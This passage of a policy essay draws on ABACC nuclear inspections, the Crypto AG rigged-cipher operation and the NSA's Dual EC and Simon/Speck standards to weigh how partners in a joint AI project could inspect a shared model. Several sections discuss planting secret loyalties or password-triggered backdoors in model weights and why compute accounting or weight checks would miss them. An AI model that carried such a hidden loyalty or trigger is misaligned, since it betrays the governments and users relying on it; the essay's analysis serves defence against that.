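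People who work with uranium are more likely to notice anything odd in someone else's plant. Partners in a joint AI project would likewise want inspectors who have trained large models themselves, but the draft treaty's limits on members' own training runs would make such people scarce.

Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where. The inspectors check the accounts, measure the material, take samples for laboratory analysis, and put seals and cameras on anything that should stay in place. In 2024 they carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made another 61 visits to check that plants still matched their declared designs.

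| ABACC's work in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Full stocktakes of material | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil had a third of the facilities but took up 71% of the inspectors' time, partly because a Brazilian power station was moving spent fuel into storage and inspectors had to be there almost continuously from April to September. So although the two countries control the agency equally, its inspectors go where the material needs monitoring. The number of inspections rose to 119 in 2025, according to ABACC.

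The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checks the same plants as ABACC under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994. The two agencies inspect together and share equipment to avoid duplicating work. ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint visits, and in 2024 ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries.

An outside inspectorate is useful because two countries that inspected only each other could agree to ignore violations. Similarly, a leading member of an AI project might persuade one partner to keep quiet about tampering in return for a favour. This would be harder if every partner had its own right to inspect, because the leading member would have to persuade all of them.

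ABACC found no evidence of a violation in 2024 and has never publicly accused either country of diverting material. Its record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about access, but very little about whether Argentina would act if its inspectors caught Brazil cheating.

### Why two rivals let each other in

For decades, Brazil and Argentina hid nuclear work with military uses from each other and everyone else. Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, trace the rivalry to 1951, when Argentina's president, Juan Perón, falsely announced that Argentine scientists had mastered nuclear fusion. Brazil set up its own research programme in response, and two years later one of its agents secretly commissioned uranium centrifuges from West German scientists. In 2005 former president José Sarney confirmed that Brazil's military had later sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina.

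Secrecy left Brazil and Argentina unsure how far each other's nuclear programmes had advanced, so each had reason to plan for the worst. A Brazilian bomb would probably have led to an Argentine one, and both countries would have paid for weapons that left them no safer. Because their programmes were roughly comparable, neither could count on winning such a race. If both gave up secrecy, each would lose the chance of an advantage it might never obtain, but would learn what its rival was doing. The civilian governments that replaced military rule in the 1980s had a further motive, because inspections would also help them monitor their own armed forces.

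By inspecting each other, Brazil and Argentina could also reassure other countries while keeping some control over how the inspections worked. Both found the IAEA's inspections intrusive and wanted to keep the right to build nuclear-powered submarines.

Accounts differ on whether the inspections created trust between Brazil and Argentina or followed from it. Squassoni and Fite credit political decisions to abandon the weapons programmes, which the return of civilian rule made easier. The sequence of events supports their view, since the two presidents toured each other's once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, several years before ABACC existed. The opposing view is that founding ABACC turned a long rivalry into a partnership and prepared both countries to join treaties they had refused to sign, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Brazil ratified in 1998.

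Brazil and Argentina probably trusted each other somewhat before inspections began, and the inspections probably made that trust last. A president's tour can show goodwill, but it takes inspectors to account for every kilogram of uranium. Regular inspections also continue after the leaders who agreed to them leave office. A later Brazilian government that wanted a bomb would have had to deceive the Argentine technicians at its plants or send them home, which would have been a warning.

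Squassoni and Fite report that a former head of Brazil's atomic energy agency claimed the military kept working on a bomb after President Fernando Collor de Mello ended the programme, and had obtained enriched uranium from an unnamed source. The Brazilian government denied the claim. Collor governed from 1990 to 1992, so any such work might have overlapped with ABACC's early inspections. Inspectors who mostly check declared material could have missed it. As of 2005, neither country had signed the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors more access to places where a government has declared no material.

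This history is only partly encouraging for a joint AI project. Brazil and Argentina accepted inspections once they had largely decided to stop competing, so the case doesn't show that inspection can restrain a government determined to cheat.

### The screens at Resende

The most serious dispute over access was between Brazil and the IAEA and concerned a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Power stations typically need 3% to 5%, and bombs about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in a "cascade". Inspectors take a close interest in centrifuges because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

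In early 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at the unfinished plant, but offered to let them test the uranium going in and coming out, as well as the surrounding area. According to the Arms Control Association, a US research group, Brazil said its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if outsiders saw it. The government said the technology had taken $1 billion and twenty years of research to develop, MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported. Brazil's engineers had used two magnetic bearings in each centrifuge instead of one, and reportedly feared that the two hours they would have before an inspection would not be enough to cover the machines.

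IAEA officials did not suspect Brazil of building a bomb, but they worried about the precedent while the agency was demanding more openness from Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) criticised Brazil and pointed out that the agency was also inspecting ten other centrifuge plants.

Others doubted that the screens protected a Brazilian invention. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* considered it more likely that they hid the design's origin. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he had also helped Brazil. Inspectors who saw the centrifuges might have recognised a design from Urenco, the European enrichment company. The screens would have hidden either a trade secret or a stolen design, so the inspectors could not tell which explanation was true. Partners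 in an AI project would face the same uncertainty if the leading member withheld part of its training code as a trade secret.

The two sides settled the dispute in late 2004. In October, three inspectors visited the plant to find out whether they could still do their job under Brazil's restrictions. They saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not other components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The IAEA accepted the restrictions in November. Under the apparent terms described by Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could cover the bearings in the first of the plant's four modules but had to redesign the casings for the others, and the IAEA would add surveillance where the gas entered and left the cascades. The plant opened in May 2006.

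Inspectors can learn a lot by measuring the uranium that enters and leaves an enrichment plant, because centrifuges neither create nor destroy uranium. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium and turns it into fuel with 4% uranium-235, leaving waste with 0.3%. It must produce about 111 kilograms of fuel and 889 of waste. If the inspectors weighed only 100 kilograms of fuel, they would ask where the other 11 had gone. If the plant had made 90% uranium instead, the same supply would have yielded less than 5 kilograms.

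The balance would not reveal undeclared uranium fed in through a hidden connection, so the pipes and valves mattered more to the inspectors than the bearings. They could check whether the cascade had only the declared connections. Dust samples can also help, since enriched uranium leaves tiny particles behind.

The compromise let inspectors check what Brazil was doing with the plant, but they could not establish where the design came from or how powerful the machines were. Squassoni and Fite note that the secrecy left the plant's real efficiency unknown. Some observers estimated that it could make enough material for six bombs a year, which Brazil vigorously denied. Without knowing the plant's capacity, other countries could not calculate how long Brazil would need to make a bomb if it expelled the inspectors.

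The inspections at Resende continue. In December 2025, six ABACC and six IAEA inspectors trained together there and at a laboratory in Rio, according to ABACC (2025).

### Uranium that goes to sea

Brazil's planned nuclear submarine raises a harder problem, because inspectors can't follow its fuel out to sea. Article 13 of the four-party agreement lets a country use safeguarded uranium to power a submarine if it agrees on special procedures with the IAEA and promises not to use the material for weapons while those procedures apply.

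Brazil asked to begin talks on these procedures in December 2021 and submitted a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the slow progress of the talks. The agency has to confirm that nobody diverts the fuel, while Brazil wants to protect classified details of the fuel and the reactor. In September 2024, Brazil provided updated design information for a prototype reactor on land, and inspectors tested a way of checking the building without seeing what Brazil considered sensitive. A year later, Japan's representative on the IAEA's board welcomed faster progress (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). But the procedures were still under development when Brazil addressed the 2026 NPT review conference.

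The negotiators still have time, because Brazil's nuclear submarine will not be ready until 2038, 13 years late (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*).

A joint AI project would meet a similar problem much sooner. Its members' armed forces would probably want to fine-tune the shared model on classified material and keep foreign inspectors away from the result. Inspectors could fingerprint the model before an army took it, just as they can measure a submarine's fuel before it goes to sea. When the fuel comes back, they can measure it again and check whether the reactor used as much as it should have. But an army's fine-tuning would legitimately change the weights, and inspectors have no equivalent way to calculate how much they should have changed.

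### What an AI inspector could count

Nuclear inspectors also know how much missing material would be dangerous. The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. ABACC was responsible for 4,780 significant quantities in 2025, though some of this material would need a great deal of processing before use in a weapon.

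Accounts of nuclear material are not exact. If a large reprocessing plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. So inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. Still, they know what they are measuring and how large the error might be.

Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what is there and checking it against the accounts. They can't detect a secret loyalty in an AI model this way, because adding one doesn't change how many numbers the model contains. A few hundred training documents can plant a simple trigger, though nobody knows how many it would take to plant a broad loyalty. Accounting also can't reveal a stolen model, because someone can copy the weights and alter the copy while leaving the original untouched.

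Partners could count computing power instead. A training run on 200,000 chips for 90 days uses 18 million chip-days, and an inspector could compare that total with the declared training steps. This should expose a second large training run on the same chips. But if planting a loyalty in the model took 1,000 chips for ten days, it would use 10,000 chip-days, about 0.06% of the total and too little to show up in accounts accurate to 1%. At Resende, measurements could partly make up for inspectors not seeing the centrifuges, because physics determines how much uranium must come out. But if the leading member hid its training code, partners could see all the data and the finished weights and still not know whether that data should have produced those weights.

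### Equal standing

Mutual inspection can work between countries of unequal power. Brazil has more than four times as many people as Argentina, but each has nuclear plants that the other wants to see. If Brazil turned away an Argentine inspector, Argentina could turn away a Brazilian one, and both would lose access they value. This gives both governments a reason to keep allowing inspections without asking a court or a third country to intervene.

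In a joint AI project with one training run, the leading member would hold nearly all the records worth inspecting. If it refused access, its partners would have no similar records to withhold in return. They would have to threaten a much bigger step than cancelling an inspection, such as stopping payments or blocking the model's release.

Partners could copy ABACC's equal division of posts even if votes in the rest of the project were unequal. The United States could hold 52% of the votes under the draft treaty and still appoint only one in nine members of the inspecting body. Its data centres would receive most of the inspections, because most of the training would take place there. Brazil also receives more inspections than Argentina, but it controls half of the agency, and the same rules bind Argentina. The United States would be inspected by eight other governments that have little of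 their own for American inspectors to examine.

Dividing the work could give the partners more to offer. If the United States ran pre-training while Japan and the Netherlands ran parts of post-training, each would hold records that the others needed to check. An American official who wanted to see the Dutch logs would have a reason to let Dutch inspectors into a data centre in Texas. This would make the partners' relationship more like that between Brazil and Argentina, but it would also give Japan and the Netherlands a better chance to plant loyalties of their own in the model.

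## Crypto AG: rigged cipher machines and a partner that kept silent

From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They had the company weaken many of the machines so that they could read the messages of buyers, some of whom were their own allies. Unlike ABACC's record, this case shows what governments did when they learned of cheating. The intelligence services of at least seven other countries learned that the machines were weak, and there is no sign that any warned the buyers.

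Most of the evidence comes from a history that the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both, and the Swiss broadcaster SRF also had access. Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020) summarises them. Both histories reflect the views of people who ran the operation and may exaggerate its successes. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) accepted the CIA history as genuine but found mistakes in its account of Switzerland.

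### A cipher that only looks strong

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed in 1951 to sell the company's best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released its first fully electronic machine, which the US code-breaking agency, the NSA, had designed. The CIA and BND bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million, splitting the cost equally, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names. The company always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else.

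An electronic cipher machine turns a secret key into a long stream of ones and zeros that looks random, and mixes the stream with the message. A second machine with the same key produces the same stream and uses it to recover the message. An eavesdropper who can't predict the stream can't read the message.

In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a clever designer could make a cipher machine's stream of secret numbers seem endless but repeat often enough for the NSA's computers to exploit. Repetition weakens the cipher because the same stretch of the stream then hides two different messages. Suppose a machine turns letters into numbers and adds the same secret number to a 5 in one message and to a 12 in another. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the secret number can still subtract one result from the other and get 7. With enough of these differences, a code-breaker can guess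 that one message contains "ambassador" and check whether the guess turns part of the other message into readable text.

A stream can also be weak without repeating. Jacobs (2020), in *Maximator*, notes that code-breakers commonly attacked machines built from shift registers, simple circuits that each produce their own stream. A machine might have three registers, with 2^20, 2^21 and 2^23 possible starting positions, and at each step output whichever digit at least two of them produce. The output would have about as many ones as zeros and take an extremely long time to repeat, so it would pass simple statistical tests. Trying every combination of starting positions would take up to 2^64 attempts, or about 18 billion billion.

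But the output matches each register three quarters of the time, while a register set to the wrong starting position matches the output only about half the time. A code-breaker who guesses part of a message, such as a standard greeting, can work out a few hundred digits of the stream and test each register separately. That takes at most 2^20 + 2^21 + 2^23 attempts, or about 11.5 million.

According to Jacobs, attacks of this type became public only in the late 1980s, after intelligence services had used them for some time. Until then, a buyer could have studied the complete circuit diagram without seeing the flaw. Similarly, partners in a joint AI project could have full access to the weights and still miss a hidden loyalty if the leading member knew a way to hide it that their own experts had not yet discovered.

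### What engineers and buyers noticed

Crypto AG's engineers came closer than most of its customers to discovering that the machines were rigged, because they worked with the designs every day. In 1977 the company dismissed one of them, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Frutiger had apparently fixed the Syrians' machines without permission. Two others, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, became convinced that they could break one machine's cipher by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original message. Caflisch later designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it would be unreadable. The company built 50 machines with this cipher before managers noticed, then sold them to banks to keep them away from governments.

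The chief executive eventually told some of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government had imposed restrictions, and it seems to have quietened them. The CIA and BND also recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, whose reputation discouraged colleagues from questioning the designs. According to the BND history, the owners agreed that the weaknesses should be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if anyone found them, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". A government planting a secret loyalty in a shared model could follow both rules. The second would make it hard for inspectors to tell whether a flaw was careless or deliberate, a problem Britain had with Huawei.

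The Swiss authorities had an early chance to expose the operation. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. Army signals experts proposed obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, but it took them until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although they had found that the machine's circuits did not match its manual. The surviving files don't show that the police did anything about the mismatch. The experts turned to checking Switzerland's own machines.

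Some buyers became suspicious too, though few acted on their suspicions for long. During the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina concluded that its machines had let Britain read its messages. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and the Argentines kept buying. Jacobs reports that they had protected themselves somewhat during the war by changing their keys every hour instead of every three days. In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Buehler, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the rigging. The BND secretly provided the $1 million that the company paid for his release, and Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

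After Buehler's story reached the Swiss press, at least six countries, including Italy, Argentina and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. Others kept using the machines for years, partly because they never got round to replacing them. When the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought the company's international business in 2018, he dismissed the old allegations as rumours because he assumed its government customers had tested the machines thoroughly. Members of a joint AI project could make the same mistake if each assumed another had done the inspection. They could avoid it by recording which member tested what.

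### The quarrel over allies

The Germans were surprised by how willing the Americans were to spy on friends. One BND official complained that for Americans, "in the world of intelligence there were no friends". The targets included Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all NATO allies of both owners. The two agencies often argued about which countries should get the secure machines, and the Americans frequently wanted to sell the rigged ones to almost anyone who could be fooled into buying them.

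The argument over Turkey shows how little one partner's objection could achieve. The Germans wanted to protect Turkey, and the two owners could not agree. According to Jacobs, the Americans then gave up on Crypto AG and went to the Dutch electronics company Philips, through the Dutch agency responsible for securing government communications. Philips built a rigged version of its Aroflex cipher machine for Turkey.

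The Dutch agency did not tell its own country's code-breakers for several years. When unfamiliar coded messages began to appear from Turkey, other European services asked the code-breakers whether they were responsible. The code-breakers did not know at first what had happened. In a joint AI project, a leading member could likewise approach one office in a partner government without telling that government's inspectors.

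### Why the BND left quietly

Buehler's arrest and the publicity that followed ended the partnership. The Cold War was over, and German officials feared that exposure would cause outrage across Europe and serious political and economic damage. In 1993 the head of the BND told the CIA's director that the German government's support for the operation was fading. That September the CIA agreed to buy the German share for $17 million, roughly six times what the BND had paid for it. Senior German intelligence officers regretted the sale and blamed their political leaders.

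The BND had strong reasons not to expose the operation when it left. It had helped run the company for 23 years, taken half the profits, read other countries' messages and paid for Buehler's release. Telling the victims would have caused the scandal the BND was leaving to avoid, and angered the CIA, whose cooperation Germany still needed.

Germany's departure did not help the countries whose messages it had been reading. The CIA ran the operation alone until 2018, with no partner to argue for sparing Italy or Spain. Germany also lost access to the intelligence, and one of the BND officers involved wondered whether the Americans would now read German messages as well. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden later showed that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone.

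A right to withdraw from a joint AI project could fail in the same way. If a partner leaves because it objects to tampering but doesn't say so, the leading member loses a critic and the other members learn only that someone has left. The treaty could require a departing member to tell all the others what it knows about the model's training. A member that had taken part in the tampering would still be tempted to lie, so the treaty could also promise immunity to the first government that confessed. Competition authorities use similar offers to break up cartels. But immunity would not protect ministers from their own voters, and the BND feared public outrage more than any formal penalty.

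### The services that read along

Several European services exploited the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines without owning any part of the company. Denmark, Sweden and West Germany formed the Maximator alliance in 1976 to intercept and decode other countries' messages. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The BND told its partners how the rigged ciphers worked, but each partner had to work out for itself how to break them. An internal BND document records that the partners learned the technical details but not who owned the company.

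The Dutch also helped Philips weaken the commercial version of the Aroflex, a cipher machine of which NATO used a secure version. Reading a message from the weakened machine meant solving up to 2^24 (about 17 million) sets of equations, too many for ordinary computers at the time. Philips designed a chip that could do it in about 40 minutes, and the Dutch sold machines containing the chip to the United States and the Maximator partners. Knowing about a flaw can therefore be almost useless without the right equipment to exploit it.

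Belgium was a NATO ally and a neighbour of three Maximator members, but the group did not invite it to join because it had little code-breaking ability. It bought weakened Crypto AG machines, and both Maximator and the Five Eyes could read its messages. Countries with good code-breakers could discover the weakness and use it to read others' messages, while a less capable ally became a target. Partners in an AI project may face the same problem, because the partner most likely to find a secret loyalty in a model is also the one that whoever planted it has most reason to reward for staying silent.

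Swiss foreign intelligence discovered in autumn 1993, as the BND was leaving, that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The Swiss service set out to break the ciphers itself and later obtained technical information with American consent. When the federal police investigated Buehler's allegations in 1994, they questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company but could not establish who owned it. Swiss intelligence knew, but told the police it had no indication that foreign services were behind the company.

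GPDel concluded that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans ahead of the criminal investigation, a decision that politicians should have made. At any one time, only the service's head and one or two others knew the secret, and no defence minister learned of it until 2019. Swissinfo reported that one committee member called the arrangement a service to the country, particularly during a hostage crisis in Libya.

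Switzerland also used what it knew to protect itself. It found nothing wrong with the Crypto AG machines its own government used, but found weak ones from another Swiss supplier. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) identifies that supplier as Omnisec, whose customers included the Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS. GPDel observed that being able to check a machine's security is inseparable from being able to exploit its flaws. An inspector who finds a weakness can therefore report it, quietly fix it at home or use it against others, and Swiss intelligence chose the last two.

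### Would members of a joint AI project do the same?

Nine countries would found the joint project under Forethought's draft treaty. Seven of them (the Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands) belonged to one or the other of the two alliances that could read Crypto AG traffic. The other two, Japan and South Korea, were Crypto AG customers, but the published list doesn't show whether they received the rigged version. The seven already have private channels for sharing secrets, though that doesn't mean they would collude over an AI model. Japan and South Korea would have good reason to send their own inspectors rather than rely on the others.

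Unlike Crypto AG's customers, members of a joint project could have a say in how it is run and a right to see how the model is designed. They would also depend on the shared model, whereas the BND did not have to use the rigged machines. If the model favoured Washington over every other government, Germany would suffer along with Japan and would have a much stronger reason to object than the BND had.

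The leading member could weaken that motive by sparing the partner most likely to notice the tampering. It might give Germany a clean copy of the model, just as Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments. Partners could detect this by comparing fingerprints of the weights they run. But that comparison would not reveal tampering if everyone used the same weights and the model's answers were fair to German interests but biased against Japanese ones. Japan would have to test the model itself with questions about its own disputes.

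The kind of tampering also affects how easily partners could share the benefits. A backdoor that opens with a password is much like a weak cipher, because anyone who learns the password can use it. If a certain file code made the model leave reports out of the daily summary, a partner that discovered the code could use it to hide reports of its own. A broad loyalty to one government is harder to share. A German inspector who found that the model favoured the United States could not make it favour Germany instead, so Washington would have to offer Germany something else in return for its silence, such as intelligence or a trade concession.

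Many of the people qualified to inspect a model would probably come from intelligence agencies, which are used to keeping useful weaknesses secret. Partners could require inspectors to send every finding to all the other partners at once, and to a minister or parliamentary committee at home. Such a rule would have made it harder for three people in Bern to decide for the whole country, but wider reporting also makes leaks to the leading member more likely.

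Ordinary employees might be less help in detecting tampering with AI models than they were at Crypto AG, where engineers who knew nothing about the plan repeatedly noticed that something was wrong. If AI systems take over much of the work of building AI, as Banerjee expects, fewer people will be there to notice problems and ask about them.

Adding partners makes disclosure more likely only if some of them have nothing to gain from silence. The services that knew Crypto AG's machines were rigged did not decide independently whether to reveal it, since most had learned the secret from one another and all had something to lose by revealing it. Allied experts without such a stake later rejected cipher standards that the NSA had proposed.

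## Cipher standards proposed by the US National Security Agency

Crypto AG's customers did not know who had designed their machines. The NSA has also promoted its designs through standards bodies, where experts from allied countries can read a design before deciding whether to adopt it. Partners in a joint AI project would similarly be able to inspect a shared model before deciding whether to use it.

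The most important standards bodies here are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST writes security standards for US federal agencies, and companies around the world also follow them. ISO's members are the national standards bodies of more than 160 countries.

### A random number generator with a spare key

Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can predict. Computers collect only a little true randomness, so they use a program to stretch it into a long stream of random-looking numbers. An eavesdropper who can predict the stream can usually work out the encryption keys. In the early 2000s the NSA contributed a program of this type called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC).

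Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Adding seven copies of Q gives another point, 7Q. A computer can quickly multiply Q by a number with more than 70 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover such a number from the result.

The program keeps a secret number, s. At each step it calculates sQ and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of that point as its random number. It then calculates sP and uses a coordinate of that point as the next s.

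Suppose whoever chose the points made P equal to 3Q, and s is 7. The output reveals 7Q, and the next secret number comes from 7P. Multiplying 7Q by 3 gives 21Q, which equals 7P. Someone who knows the 3 can therefore find the next secret number, and predict everything after it, without learning the 7. In the real program the number linking P and Q is also enormous, so only someone who had kept it from the start could use it.

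In August 2007, the Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson showed this in a conference presentation, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They also dealt with the 16 binary digits that the program drops from each output. An eavesdropper can try all 65,536 possibilities, about half of which correspond to real points, and use a little more output to find the right one. Shumow and Ferguson did not know the number linking the official points, so they tested the attack with their own Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the secret number.

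They added that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Some number links any two points on these curves, so no one could tell from P and Q alone whether the designer had kept that number. As with Huawei's code, experts could prove that the design was dangerous but not that the danger was intentional.

### Nine years from question to removal

The standard's editors had raised the problem almost three years earlier. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public half of a random key, whose private half would be the number an eavesdropper needed. Another way of generating Q would have avoided this, but Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces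 the emails.

By January 2005 two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom had also understood the backdoor and applied for a patent covering both its use and its prevention. Ferguson reported the backdoor to the American standards committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. According to Kelsey's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, the committee didn't consider the backdoor a real threat. Canada's signals intelligence agency helped a little with the drafting, and Kelsey mentions no objection from it.

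As a compromise, NIST let users generate their own points P and Q, but it advised against this and certified only products that used the official ones. As far as Kelsey knows, nobody generated their own.

In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands found another fault. The generator's output was slightly biased, so it was not properly random. The obvious repair was to release fewer digits at each step, which would also have closed the backdoor. NIST published the standard that June without this change.

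A later revision made the backdoor easier to use. The 2006 version let users mix extra data, such as the time, into the secret number, which often defeated the attack. In March 2007 NIST added a calculation that made the attack work again. Its official purpose was to protect past output if someone stole the secret number, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster change that would have given the same protection without helping an eavesdropper. Partners who approve an AI model but accept its updates without close inspection could miss a similar change, because each update may come with a plausible technical reason.

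ISO adopted Dual EC before NIST did. By 2003, ISO had a draft standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC with the same constants. The NSA privately called its effort to win over ISO "a challenge in finesse". In 2005, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

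The 2007 talk prompted Schneier to warn publicly, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, that the weakness could only be described as a backdoor. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the standard. Withdrawal therefore depended on evidence that only the NSA could have supplied.

Most outside cryptographers then lost interest, because they assumed that nobody would use such a slow and discredited program. But it was in dozens of commercial products, and the security company RSA had made it the default in its BSAFE software. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

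In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST told users to stop using Dual EC and removed it from the standard in April 2014 (Route Fifty, 2014). The removal came more than six years after the conference talk and more than nine years after Kelsey's email. ISO also withdrew its approval.

Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had no objection to others using different constants. This innocent explanation doesn't account for the payment to RSA or the ban on discussing a safer Q. George also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in practice. A team including Bernstein had just done so by putting its own constants into commercial software. With a small computing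 cluster, the team broke connections made with one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and with another in about an hour. Still, nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds the number for the official points.

### Why the warnings did not work

Publication let outside researchers analyse the bias, and the 2007 talk made the backdoor widely known. But the Certicom researchers, who took part in the American committee's discussions, had understood the backdoor more than two years before the talk, so secrecy was not the only obstacle to exposing it. NIST's free publication still helped outsiders a good deal, because ISO and the American committee charged enough for their documents to discourage outside readers. A joint AI project would probably keep its weights and training data secret, so it would lose most of this free outside help and depend on its appointed inspectors.

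NIST's experience also suggests that inspectors can have full access and still depend on the organisation they are meant to check. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, lists what went wrong: NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves, and the editors played down outside criticism, wanted existing products to remain compliant, and kept poor records. In one internal draft, Kelsey had written "here's the limit of my competence" next to a passage on the generator's mathematics and asked whether someone such as "one of the NSA guys" could check it.

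According to NIST, its outside advisory board concluded in July 2014 that the institute could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. If a partner's inspectors asked the leading member's engineers to explain suspicious training code, the partner would be in much the same position as Kelsey.

A joint project could also reverse the burden of proof. Its treaty could give the leading member, say, 60 days to rule out a backdoor or replace the component once a partner has shown that a backdoor is possible. Otherwise, the component's approval would lapse. Under this rule, the August 2007 talk would have been enough to remove Dual EC by the end of that year. The project would need some filter against frivolous complaints, since a partner could otherwise hold up every release.

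Threatpost reported that Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer who took part in the review of NIST, thought the backdoor might have harmed few users but had considerably damaged NIST's credibility. The NSA lost even more credibility, and its next proposals to ISO were already under way.

### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to ISO in October 2014. ISO's approval matters partly because World Trade Organization agreements urge governments to base their rules on international standards, as Ashur and Luykx point out in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. A country that distrusted the ciphers would therefore have found it harder to keep out products that used them.

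Both ciphers were fully public, and nobody had broken them. They consist of a few simple operations, which leave no obvious place for a hidden constant like Dual EC's Q. The worry was that the NSA might know of an attack that academics had not discovered, as code-breakers once knew of attacks on shift registers before academics did.

Delegates therefore asked the NSA which attacks its designers had tried and how they had chosen each feature, information that cipher designers normally publish. The NSA replied that it could not release its internal analysis. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, its officials questioned their critics' expertise. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) reports that a German delegate afterwards wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were "very concerned". Experts from Japan and Israel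 were worried too. The Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, said "I don't trust the designers", citing the Snowden documents.

Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, disagreed with other allies and supported the ciphers because nobody had managed to break them, though Mitchell also described trust in American government participants as "now non-existent". The NSA said it firmly believed that both ciphers were secure.

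In 2017 the Americans distributed a 22-page paper on the design, but it settled little. One dispute was over the number of rounds in Simon, which scrambles each piece of data in a series of similar rounds. Extra rounds make it slower but harder to break. The safety margin is the share of rounds that the best attack cannot reach. In its paper, the NSA put this margin at more than 25% for every version.

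Delegates tried to reproduce the figure. For a 68-round version, the paper gave 37 rounds as the starting point for an attack, added up to 50% for a known way of strengthening it, and mentioned extra rounds at the beginning and end. One extra round at each end brings the total to 37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 rounds, a margin of about 15%. When delegates objected, the NSA called the 50% a very cautious upper limit and replaced it with 25%. That raises the margin to 29%, but the change rested partly on internal analysis that the delegates could not see.

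In Berlin in October 2017, delegates asked NSA representatives whether the agency had known, when it released the ciphers, about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The representatives refused to answer. Partners in a joint AI project could ask a leading member whether it knows of a way to hide a loyalty in the model that their tests would miss. The member might lie, but an official who signs a false answer takes a bigger risk than one who is never asked.

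### Refusal without proof

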